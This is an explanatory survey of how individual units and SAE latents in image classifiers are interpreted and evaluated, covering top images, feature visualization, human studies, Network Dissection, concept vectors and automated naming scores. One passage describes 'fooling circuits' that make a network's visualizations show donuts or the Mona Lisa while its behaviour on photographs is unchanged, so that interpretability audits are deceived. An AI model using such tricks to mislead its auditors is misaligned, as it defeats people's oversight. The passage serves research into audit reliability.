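Top images come from one extreme of a unit's activation range. To find out how much of a unit's effect on the classifier comes from that extreme, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set the channels of an image classifier, ResNet-50, to zero one at a time and measured how much the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For each channel, they then sorted the photographs by activation and added up the changes, starting with the photographs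 that activated the channel most.

| Photographs included, strongest first | Average share of a channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77% |

The top 15 photographs are a sensible place to start, because each accounts for nearly nine times as much of the effect as an average photograph. But more than 99% of the effect comes from the other photographs.

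The photographs that activate a feature less strongly sometimes show weaker cases of what appears in its top images, but not always. One channel that Oikarinen and Weng examined responds to birds at all activation levels, although the kind of bird varies with the level. Another, neuron 136 in the last block of layers, responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so anyone who saw only its top images would conclude that it detects skiing and miss the animals.

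A simple way to catch this is to divide the unit's activation range into bands and look at a few images from each. Drawing images uniformly at random works badly, because a unit that fires on 1% of images will fire on about one in a sample of 100. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses *importance sampling* instead. It draws an image more often if the unit's activation and an automatic guess about the image's content are both far from average. It then corrects for the uneven sampling by weighting each image by *p*/*q*, where *p* is the image's probability under uniform sampling and *q* is the probability actually used. Estimating how well a description correlates with a unit across the whole dataset took about 30 times fewer labeled images this way than with uniform sampling. Without the automatic guesses, sampling according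 to the square of the unit's standardized activation was less efficient but still much better than uniform sampling.

The same team points out that top images cannot show whether every picture with the feature activates the unit. All nine top images may show skiing even if most pictures of skiers do not activate the unit. To test this, a researcher has to choose images by their content, for example by collecting pictures of skiers and checking the unit's value on each.

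### Near misses

A *near miss* is an image that closely resembles the top images but produces low activation in the unit. If the top images all show yellow birds with striped wings, the researcher can test whether the stripes matter with an image of a yellow bird with plain wings. To find near misses, the researcher can search for images whose full representations in the model are similar to those of the top images, then select the ones on which the unit's activation is low.

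Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, built a test from pairs of this kind. They sampled 1,000 SAE latents and found five pairs of held-out images for each. The two images in a pair have similar representations but very different values of the latent. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, saw an explanation of the latent and predicted which image had the higher value. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For latents of DINOv3, the accuracies were:

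| Explanation | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top images and low-activating images | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |

Low-activating images raised accuracy by 6.7 percentage points on birds but only 2.2 on ImageNet, probably because a low-activating image in a bird dataset still shows a bird and is therefore fairly similar to the top-activating images. In ImageNet, a low-activating image for a bird feature could show a truck. Choosing low-activating images that resemble the top-activating ones should therefore help more than choosing them at random.

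The judge was a language model, so the figures do not measure how well people would do. Gu and colleagues also left out latents with more than 20% of their activation on the background, including many of those most likely to depend on the scene.

### Synthesizing an image

Near misses can separate two properties only if the dataset contains images with one but not the other. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel point out that the top images for a unit that responds to feathers will probably show birds, along with beaks, claws and blue sky. *Feature visualization* is meant to avoid this problem by generating an image that contains only what activates the unit.

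Feature visualization keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. If *f*(*x*) is the unit's value on image *x*, the aim is to find

*x*\* = arg max *f*(*x*),

the image with the highest value. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes the usual search, called gradient ascent:

1. Start from an image *x*, typically random noise.
2. Compute the gradient ∂*f*/∂*x*, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the unit's value would rise if that pixel increased.
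3. Replace *x* with *x* + η ∂*f*/∂*x*, where η is a small step size.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps or until the value stops rising.

The search finds a local maximum, so different starting images can lead to different results.

In this plain form, it often produces fine, high-frequency patterns that excite the unit but look meaningless to people. *Probing the Probes* uses the common remedy of randomly transforming the image after each step, for instance by shifting or rotating it slightly. Patterns that depend on the exact position of each pixel then no longer excite the unit. For polysemantic units, researchers synthesize several images at once and reward differences between them, so that they do not all show the same property. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel set this reward as high as they could while every synthetic image still excited the unit at least as much as the photograph that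 excited it most. Each batch took between 2 and 90 minutes on one graphics card.

These additions make the images easier to read, but they also influence what the images show. If a visualization looks like clean, natural feathers, the rules that favor natural-looking images may be partly responsible. With weaker rules, the search can end at what *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls "fooling" inputs, which excite the unit without resembling any natural image. Some newer methods keep the results realistic by using an image generator guided by a text prompt, but the same paper argues that summarizing a unit's responses as a prompt loses information, particularly for units inside the model.

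Gu and colleagues synthesize images without a search. They start from a photograph's patch vectors and change one latent's contribution to them:

*h*′ = *h* + (γ − 1) *z* *w*.

Here *h* is a patch vector, *z* is the latent's value in that patch, *w* is the latent's direction, and γ is the factor that scales the latent. The scaling is applied only in the patches where the latent is most active, and a separately trained decoder turns the changed vectors back into a picture. Comparing pictures with the latent scaled down and scaled up can distinguish two latents that activate on the same plumage, where one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is.

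In the test with DINOv3, adding these pictures to the top-activating and low-activating images raised accuracy on birds from 73.0% to 74.8% but lowered it on ImageNet from 76.9% to 76.2%. The decoder also has to fill in any details the vectors don't specify, so some of the visible change may come from the decoder rather than the latent.

### Early tests with people

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to measure whether top images and feature visualizations help people predict what a unit inside a network does. Researchers had already been using both for years. The experiment used channels of InceptionV1, the classifier with the curve detectors.

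On each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least. The participant had to choose which of two new photographs also activated the channel strongly. The 18 explanatory images were photographs in some trials and feature visualizations in others.

The researchers had intended the photographs as a simple baseline. With ten participants, accuracy was 92% with photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and close to 50% with no explanatory images. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 participants, accuracy was 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. It was still higher with photographs, at 73% compared with 64%, when participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. Experts did no better than other participants.

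Borowski and colleagues made the test easy because they wanted an upper limit on how helpful the images could be. They took the two photographs to choose between from opposite extremes of the channel's activation range. Under these conditions, someone who mistook the water unit for a duck detector would still choose correctly about 97% of the time. The 92% accuracy therefore shows that people can match a new photograph to the top images, but not that they have identified the property that drives the unit.

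In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict how covering part of an image would affect a unit's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activated the unit and made two copies, each with a plain square over a different place. One square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and the other where it lowered it least. Participants chose the copy that still activated the unit more. For example, someone who knew that the unit responded to a dog's eyes would choose the copy with the eyes visible.

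These experiments test a response claim. Feature visualizations should have had an advantage, because they are supposed to isolate the cause. The participants were 323 crowdworkers and the two first authors, who took part as experts. Crowdworkers scored 60% with no explanatory images and 67% with feature visualizations. They scored 66–67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and feature visualizations, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The experts did only 1–6% better.

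People can reach 60% without any explanation because the most important square often covers the main object. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible was right 63% of the time, so people who saw the explanatory images did only about 4 percentage points better than this rule. All the squares had the same size and shape and could not always cover exactly the relevant part, which may have lowered every score.

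### Nine models and a harder version

In 2023 Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the first task, choosing between two photographs, to test nine models. These ranged from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) to much larger recent networks, and their training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million. The researchers tested 767 units and analyzed 76,000 responses from crowdworkers. Accuracy with photographs was around 80% for every model, and feature visualizations helped less than photographs for every model on which they were tested. Units in larger models, or in models trained on more images, were no easier for people to predict.

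They then made the task harder for two of the models, ResNet-50 and a version trained on captions, as CLIP was. The explanatory images stayed the same, but the strong test photograph now came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations rather than the very top. Accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile and further at the lower two. With feature visualizations, it was near chance at the 99th percentile. Units that people had found easy in the original task were not reliably easy in the harder one.

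The test photographs might now show something different from the explanatory images. The researchers replied that the units' activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, so images at the 95th percentile should reflect the same kind of behavior as those at the top. But the content of the images can change even when the activations taper smoothly. Neuron 136 moves from skiing to dogs along a continuous scale, and someone who learned "skiing" from its top images could not predict its response to dogs. Whether or not the test photographs showed something different, the result is evidence against using top images as a guide to the whole range.

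### The elimination shortcut

Another weakness of all these two-photograph tasks is that participants also see images that activate the unit least, and can use them to rule out one of the answers. If these low-activation images all show corn and one of the test photographs shows corn, the other is probably correct, and participants can choose it without knowing what the unit responds to.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens. It repeated the 2023 task for two of the models but replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, around place 25,000 of 50,000. Those images reveal little or nothing about what activates the unit, so participants should have scored at chance, which is 50%. For ResNet-50, 62 participants scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials. For ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, 46 participants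 scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials. Both scores are significantly above chance.

The original study ranked ResNet-50 above ViT-B/32, at 83% to 80%. The ranking reverses with the new baselines, because ResNet-50 is 23 percentage points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is more than 26 points above its own.

Subtraction is one possible correction. If elimination solves some trials and understanding has to solve the rest, the appropriate figure is instead the share of the remaining trials that people got right. This is (83 − 60)/(100 − 60), or 57.5%, for ResNet-50 and (80 − 53.6)/(100 − 53.6), or 56.9%, for ViT-B/32, which makes the two models practically equal. The control shows that raw scores from the older task are not comparable between models, but it is still unclear which of the two is easier to interpret.

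Weakly activating images are still useful for forming a hypothesis, but they cause problems in a test where the wrong answer resembles them. Gu and colleagues avoid most of these problems by pairing test images that look alike, so ruling out a broad category is seldom enough to find the answer.

### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that participants can't answer by elimination. In the first, participants click where they expect the feature to appear in a new image. In the second, they describe the feature in their own words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

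The study covered six vision transformers. Two were classifiers trained on labeled images, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B. The others were DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, all in ViT-B's size class. For each model, the researchers trained a TopK SAE with *K* = 38 on the patch vectors of the last layer they considered. To get comparable latents, they used the same 559 ImageNet photographs for every model and picked the three latents that mattered most to a linear classifier's prediction on each photograph. This produced 1,677 click trials and about 500 to 1,300 different latents for each model.

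Participants saw a feature visualization, nine top images and a heatmap for each top image. The heatmaps came from RISE, an attribution method that repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records how the latent's value changes. The study scored each participant's click on the new image against that image's RISE heatmap, which participants did not see.

The score starts from *p*, the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than at the click. The corresponding share for the average heatmap value is *p*_μ. The score is then

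- *s* = 0.5 × *p*/*p*_μ if *p* is below *p*_μ,
- *s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *p*_μ)/(1 − *p*_μ) otherwise.

Suppose 70% of the pixels are at or below the average. A click at the 85th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.3 = 0.75, and a click at the 35th percentile scores 0.25. A click on a pixel with exactly the average value scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance.

A random click is equally likely to land at any percentile, so its average score is 0.75 − 0.5*p*_μ, or 0.40 in this example, rather than 0.5. Random clicks score lower when a latent's activity is concentrated in a small area, because most pixels are then below the average. This effect can't explain the main results, because the models with the most concentrated latents tended to score highest.

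The researchers scored the descriptions with two automatic measures. *Plausibility* is the similarity, according to a version of CLIP, between a description and small crops around the heatmap's peak in the top nine images. Descriptions paired with the wrong latents have an average plausibility of 0.19. *Agreement* is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent.

About 440 people took part, and 377 passed the quality checks. The table gives the median for each model. The click score, which the paper calls *localizability*, is out of 100.

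| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability | 80.3 | 86 | 71 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on localizability, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2, which scored lowest on localizability and agreement. Researchers should not treat their confidence in a reading of the top images as evidence that it is correct.

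Part of ViT-B's lead may come from how the researchers chose the latents. They picked those that mattered for classifying ImageNet photographs, which probably favors a model trained to classify labeled photographs. DINOv2 and CLIP may have latents that people would find clear but that hardly matter for ImageNet categories.

### Limits of the click test

The click task can catch mistakes that the older task missed. A person who mistakes a water latent for a duck latent will click on the duck, and if the heatmap correctly highlights the water, the score will be low. But the task can't distinguish between two properties in the same place, such as the color of a wing and its texture. It also doesn't rule out guessing from the picture alone. People who click on the main object may do fairly well, as they did in the experiment with covered images. A control group with no explanatory images would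 show how well people do by guessing.

The heatmaps used to score participants are also only estimates. Participants learn from RISE heatmaps and are scored against another, so any systematic error in RISE affects both. Colin and colleagues therefore rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method, HSIC. ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped from second place to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained at the bottom. Their low scores are therefore better supported than the general conclusion that foundation models are harder to interpret.

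The same caution applies to the paper's explanation of the differences. Models whose latents had more concentrated heatmaps scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for localizability and 0.99 for plausibility. But the researchers measured concentration on RISE heatmaps, which also determine the click score and the crops for plausibility. For agreement between descriptions, which is scored without heatmaps, the correlation was 0.82, just within the usual threshold for significance. ImageNet accuracy did not correlate significantly with any of the three measures, but a moderate correlation would have been very hard to detect with only six models.

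When the team trained a second SAE on each model from a different random start, between 50% and 84% of the original latents had a reasonably close match in the new one. Counting only these stable latents changed no model's localizability by more than 3.3 points, so instability does not explain the ranking. All of the latents came from the end of the network, where one would expect features closest to whole objects. The results may not hold for earlier layers, because in the 2023 study's two caption-trained models, how well people could predict a unit depended strongly on the layer.

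### Visualizations unrelated to a unit's behavior

These experiments measure how well people interpret the images that researchers give them, but they don't test whether a synthetic image reflects the unit's normal behavior. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks in which it does not.

Their first method adds a small *fooling circuit* to InceptionV1. Suppose that unit *F* responds to feathers and unit *D* to donuts. The researchers train a classifier *E* that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that arise during feature visualization. This is easy, because those images start as noise and never look like photographs. They then add three units that in effect compute

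- *B* = max(0, *D* − *kE*),
- *C* = max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*)),
- *A* = *B* + *C*,

where *k* is a very large number. On a photograph, *E* is 1, so *B* is zero and *A* equals *F*. During feature visualization, *E* is 0, so *C* is zero and *A* equals *D*. Unit *A* therefore responds to feathers in every photograph, but its visualization shows a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues did this for the entire last layer and could make the visualizations show whatever they liked, including the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%, because *E* misclassified some photographs.

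The second method needs no classifier. Feature visualization usually drives a unit far above any value it reaches on photographs. The researchers gave a layer of ResNet-50 extra computations that stay at zero when activations are within the range photographs produce and dominate the layer's output above that range. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change.

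Someone has to build these circuits deliberately, so they do not show that ordinary visualizations are wrong. They matter directly for an outside auditor, who cannot rely on visualizations of a model that its developer may have altered. For ordinary networks, they show only that an image far outside the range of photographs can be uninformative about how the network processes photographs.

To see whether something similar happens without tampering, the team examined an unmodified InceptionV1. They visualized the units in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. For every earlier layer, they compared the activations from a class's visualization with those from photographs of the class. A score of 1 means the two are as similar as activations from photographs of the same class, and 0 means they are only as similar as those from photographs of different classes. The score was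 close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where a visualization of "cat" produced activations about as similar to those from cat photographs as a photograph of a pizza would. It rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues tested one visualization method on one network and concluded that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. They have strong evidence that the network processes visualizations and natural images differently, but this doesn't show that the visualizations depict the wrong property. A synthetic cat has strange colors and no ordinary background, which would change the activity of many units unrelated to cats. The researchers accept that low-level differences are harmless, but argue that layers representing object parts should still respond alike to both kinds of image.

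They also proved a more general limit. Suppose a researcher knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest values, and what those values are. For an arbitrary neural network, no method of predicting the unit's value on other images can guarantee an error smaller than half the unit's range, because another unit can have the same extremes and behave differently everywhere else. Always guessing the midpoint achieves the same guarantee. People in the experiments predicted units better than chance from extreme images, so real units are more regular than the worst case covered by the theorem.

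Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore what a unit might respond to, but not to confirm it. They also recommend always pairing it with images from a dataset. Dataset images don't protect against a dishonest developer either, because other researchers have shown how to manipulate which images activate a unit most.

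## Naming a feature with labels or a language model

A person can study the top images of a few hundred units, but a single SAE may have 24,576 latents. To name every unit, researchers automate the work in one of two ways. Some compare each unit's activity with existing human labels on a set of images. Others use a language model, or a caption-matching model such as CLIP, to produce the name. Both methods give each unit a name and a score, but a wrong name can get a good score.

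### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, pioneered naming with labels. They merged five datasets into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colors, textures, object parts, objects and scenes. Most labels come with a *mask*, the set of pixels that the concept covers. The method names each unit of a convolutional network in five steps:

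1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map, which is the grid of values it takes across the image.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, compute the *intersection over union* (IoU). This is the number of pixels that are both marked and in the concept's mask, divided by the number that are in at least one of the two. Both counts run over the whole dataset.
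5. Keep the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

For example, 1,000 pictures of 50,000 pixels each contain 50 million pixels, and the marked area is 0.5% of these, or 250,000 pixels. Suppose the unit responds to water, but its coarse map also covers nearby ducks and boats.

| Concept | Pixels in mask | Overlap with marked area | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 1,050,000 | 0.190 |
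| Duck | 100,000 | 30,000 | 320,000 | 0.094 |
| Boat | 150,000 | 12,000 | 388,000 | 0.031 |

The unit gets the name "water". Masks improve on image labels here because ducks and water appear in the same pictures but cover different pixels. They don't prove the name is right, since a unit can be active in one place because of something elsewhere in the picture, like the "Despair" latent that fired on the floor.

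A unit with 80% of its marked area on water has an IoU of only 0.19 because the threshold limits the marked area to 0.5% of all pixels, while water covers 2%. Even a perfect water detector could not score above 0.25. If the unit is about equally active throughout the dataset, a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, or less than 0.02%, cannot reach the cutoff of 0.04.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects to the method because only a small fraction of units has an IoU above 0.04 with any concept, even in ResNet, which Bau and colleagues describe as the most interpretable network. Some of those low scores may come from the threshold rather than a poor match, which partly answers the objection. The paper also objects that a matching name does not show what the network does with the unit, and this is harder to answer.

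Bau and colleagues also had people check the names. For each unit in AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters looked at the 15 image patches that activated it most strongly and judged whether a phrase described most of them. Among units that people could describe, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of the names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic names, compared with 82% of the human ones, because Broden has too few labels for simple visual patterns.

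Bau and colleagues also used the method to test whether neurons are a sensible choice of unit. They applied a random rotation to one layer of AlexNet, which preserves all the layer's information but replaces its 256 units with random directions. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. This is evidence against the older finding that neurons are no more interpretable than random directions, at least for this network and this list of concepts.

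### One model, two sets of names

If Broden had no label for water, the unit in the example would be named "duck", with an IoU more than twice the cutoff. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit will score badly if its concept is missing from the dataset. Such a unit can also score well under the name of something that usually appears next to the missing concept, and the output won't show that a better name exists.

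Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much names depend on the probe dataset. They ran Network Dissection twice on the same ResNet-18, which recognizes 365 kinds of scene, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), both parts of Broden. Of 123 neurons they named with both datasets, 60 got very different names. An earlier version with a supplement, *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), lists all 123 and reports 69 with very different names.

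| Neuron | Name from ADE20k | IoU | Name from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 318 | computer | 0.079 | TV | 0.251 |
| 47 | pool table | 0.135 | airplane | 0.079 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |

Neuron 47 appears to be a case of a missing concept. On ADE20k, its IoU with pool tables is more than three times the cutoff. On Pascal, that IoU is 0.002, probably because Pascal has very few pool tables, and the neuron passes the cutoff as an airplane detector instead. A researcher who had used only Pascal would have had no reason to doubt the airplane label.

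The neurons could also be polysemantic, with each dataset revealing a different half of what they respond to. The supplement argues against this because only 7 of the 69 neurons score above 0.04 for both of their names. This evidence is weak, and some of the 69 may well be polysemantic. A concept that is rare in a dataset gets a low IoU there whatever the neuron does. The two datasets also use different words for the same thing. ADE20k's label for a bus is "autobus", so neuron 257 and other neurons with the Pascal name "bus" score zero in the supplement's ADE20k lookup for "bus".

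The two datasets differ in their images as well as their labels. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. When Ramaswamy and colleagues used the labeled concepts to predict the network's output, "dog" appeared important for recognizing corn fields with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

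### Concept activation vectors

Network Dissection starts with a unit and looks for a concept. *Concept activation vectors* work in the opposite direction, starting with a concept and looking for a direction in the representation. In the procedure that *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced, a researcher collects positive examples, such as photographs of striped objects, and negative examples, such as random photographs. A linear classifier then learns to separate the representations of the two sets. It assigns an image to the concept if

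*v* · *a* + *b* > 0,

where *a* is the image's representation. The vector *v* is the concept activation vector.

Researchers often use such a vector to test whether a concept influences a model's score for a class. They compute how fast the class score would change if the representation moved slightly along *v*. The *TCAV score* is the share of the class's images for which the class score would rise. If it is 0.9 for "striped" and "zebra", moving the representation slightly toward "striped" would raise the zebra score for 90% of zebra images.

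The label of the vector comes from whoever chose the examples, and the examples contain more than the concept. Suppose that a representation includes a direction *d*_duck whenever a picture shows a duck and *d*_water whenever it shows water. One simple linear classifier uses the difference between the average positive and the average negative example. Its vector is

*v* = *d*_duck + (*p*₊ − *p*₋) *d*_water,

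where *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the shares of positive and negative examples that show water. In the collection of 10,000 photographs from the first section, 95% of the duck pictures show water but only 0.3% of the others do. The "duck" vector is therefore *d*_duck + 0.95 *d*_water, or almost half water. If the researcher picks negative examples of which 95% show water, the second term disappears. The collection has only 25 pictures of water without ducks, so this would take some searching. Other linear classifiers would give a different mixture, but they learn from the same ambiguous examples.

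In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect with computer-generated pictures of colored, textured shapes. They trained one network on pictures with every combination of color and shape, a second on pictures in which only triangles were red, and a third on pictures in which red and triangles always appeared together. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first network, were slightly similar in the second, and were nearly identical in the third.

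They then examined the class "striped triangles" in the second network. Color is irrelevant to this class, and the network correctly classified all 2,374 of its test pictures, but "red" still had a high TCAV score. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably does not use red and that the "red" vector also encoded "triangle". They are likely right, but red could raise the class score slightly without changing any answers. The networks also learned from the skewed pictures, so the link between red and triangles may be in the network as well as in the examples.

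A vector can encode position in the same way. When the striped examples had stripes only on the left, the vector represented stripes on the left. Photographers tend to center their subjects, so a vector from ordinary photographs could represent a concept specifically in the middle of the frame. For convolutional networks, Nicolson and colleagues recommend arranging the vector's entries by image position and plotting their sizes to show whether some positions count more than others.

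The choice of layer matters too. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the vector for "striped" separated its examples with over 96% accuracy in every layer tested. Near the end of the network, its TCAV score indicated that stripes raise the scores for "tiger" and "leopard", but in earlier layers it indicated no such influence. Two vectors with the same label can therefore behave differently even when both separate the examples accurately.

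Ramaswamy and colleagues found similar disagreement across datasets when they trained vectors for 32 concepts on ADE20k and again on Pascal. The vectors identified their concepts well within their own dataset, but the average cosine similarity between the two versions was only about 0.08. Identical directions have a similarity of 1, and the similarity between random directions in a representation of this size typically differs from zero by about 0.04. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, since many weightings of 512 correlated numbers can predict a concept about equally well. But a TCAV score depends on the exact direction, so it can change with the dataset even if both vectors are good classifiers.

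### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Someone who says a network recognizes bathrooms by their toilets and showers assumes that it can detect both. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this kind of assumption by training linear classifiers for each concept on the representations of an ImageNet network. They scored the classifiers by normalized average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with the concept above those without it, and adjusts for how common the concept is.

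The median was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for the 365 scene classes that researchers use them to explain. For a bird dataset, the median was 2.3% for concepts such as the color of a body part and 65.9% for the species. The scene network scored 43.3% on "bathroom", while the five concepts that best explained it scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

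The network may recognize the room from other cues, and the explanation may include "shower" because showers are in bathrooms, but the numbers do not establish this. A network could also combine many weak signals for fixtures into a strong signal for a bathroom, and a linear classifier may miss a small object that the network detects in an earlier layer. Ramaswamy and colleagues call learnability a necessary condition for a correct explanation and recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This is sensible as a warning sign, but as a strict rule it would exclude some correct explanations.

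### From fixed labels to free text

Several methods depend less on a fixed list of concepts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses masks drawn by segmentation models instead of people, and combines concepts with logical operators, as in "water OR river". On ADE20k, it found no significant loss in explanation quality compared with human masks. Researchers can then test concepts that nobody has outlined by hand, but someone still has to think of the concepts to test.

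Two older methods produce names without labeled images. MILAN, from 2022, writes a description of the image regions where a neuron is active. It looks for the text with the highest pointwise mutual information,

log *p*(text | regions) − log *p*(text),

which favors descriptions that fit these regions better than they fit images in general. CLIP-Dissect, from 2023, needs a list of candidate words but no labels. CLIP scores how well each word fits each probe image, and the method chooses the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations. Any mistake CLIP makes about an image can affect the name. If CLIP gives "duck" a high score on an empty pond, the empty ponds that could have exposed the error will instead support it.

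### Scoring a name with generated images

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) compares these methods by testing the names they produce. It uses an image generator to make pictures from a name, runs them and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, and compares the unit's activations on the two sets with two measures. The *AUC* is the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. The *mean activation difference* (MAD) is the average activation on generated pictures minus the average on controls, divided by the standard deviation of the controls.

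The first test used output neurons of four classifiers, where the correct name is the class. Correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names 0.44 to 0.49. The second test used 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six models. Average AUCs were 0.44 to 0.65 for MILAN's names, 0.78 to 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect's, and 0.73 to 0.96 for those of INVERT, which uses labeled images. The score favors INVERT, which chooses its names by AUC. It disadvantages MILAN, which often produces descriptions like "white areas" or "similar patterns" that an image generator cannot draw well.

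A random name is easy to catch, but "duck" for a unit that responds to water would be much harder, because an image generator trained on captioned photographs will probably show ducks on a pond. The generated images would then activate the unit, and the wrong name would pass the test. *LINE* (2026), a newer naming method, also generates images of candidate concepts and is evaluated with CoSy's two scores, so its names and their evaluation could share this error.

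### Testing the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores themselves with the two checks described in the first section. The *missing labels* test makes a correct name too narrow by deleting each of its positive labels with a probability of one half. The *extra labels* test makes it too broad by adding random positive labels until there are twice as many. The table shows the share of units whose score fell, averaged over vision and language models.

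| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between activations and labels | 99% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Share of top images that fit the name | 99% | 0% |
| AUC as in CoSy | 53% | 100% |
| MAD | 60% | 99% |
| Correlation on top and random images only | 88% | 60% |

In the traditional check, shown in the third row, people look at a unit's top images and judge whether the name fits. This never detects a name that is too broad. If a unit responds only to dogs, for example, the name "animal" still fits all of its top images. Bau and colleagues used this check in their human evaluation.

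Both of CoSy's scores have the opposite weakness: they can reward a name that is too specific. If a unit responds to all pets but is named "dog", every generated dog activates it and most control photographs do not, so the name scores well. Generating more images would not expose the error, because that requires knowing which control photographs show dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that evaluations based only on generated images tend to favor such names.

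The last row matters because many studies save effort by scoring a name on a few top images and a few random ones. Suppose a unit fires on the 1% of images that show ducks, and 20% of images show an animal. Over the whole dataset, the label "animal" has a correlation of 0.20 with the unit. In a sample of five top images and five random ones, about one of the random images will show an animal, which gives a correlation of 0.82. In about a third of such samples, none of the random images will show an animal, and the correlation will be 1.

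Oikarinen and colleagues then tested the scores on units with a known concept, such as the output neurons of a classifier, and checked whether correct names outranked wrong ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for IoU and F1 and 0.66 for correlation computed on top-activating and random images. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out that agreement with class labels can test names only in the final layer, so it also measures an activation rate, which needs no correct answer and therefore works in earlier layers.

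Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that the tests also cover spurious correlations, because a name like "duck" is then too broad and some ducks do not activate the unit. The tests can only detect this if the probe dataset contains enough of those ducks, such as ducks on dry land.

### The autointerpretability score

Chiaburu and colleagues obtained their interpretability scores for SAEs, reported earlier, by adapting a method from research on language models, the *autointerpretability score*. It has four steps:

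1. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a captioning model describe the texture, shapes and colors in each of the 16 patches.
2. Find the ten images that activate the latent most. Give a language model the captions from five of them, along with the latent's activation in each patch on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask what concept they have in common.
3. Give a language model this concept and the captions from ten other images, namely the remaining five top images and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation in each patch.
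4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

The score for an SAE is the average over up to 200 latents.

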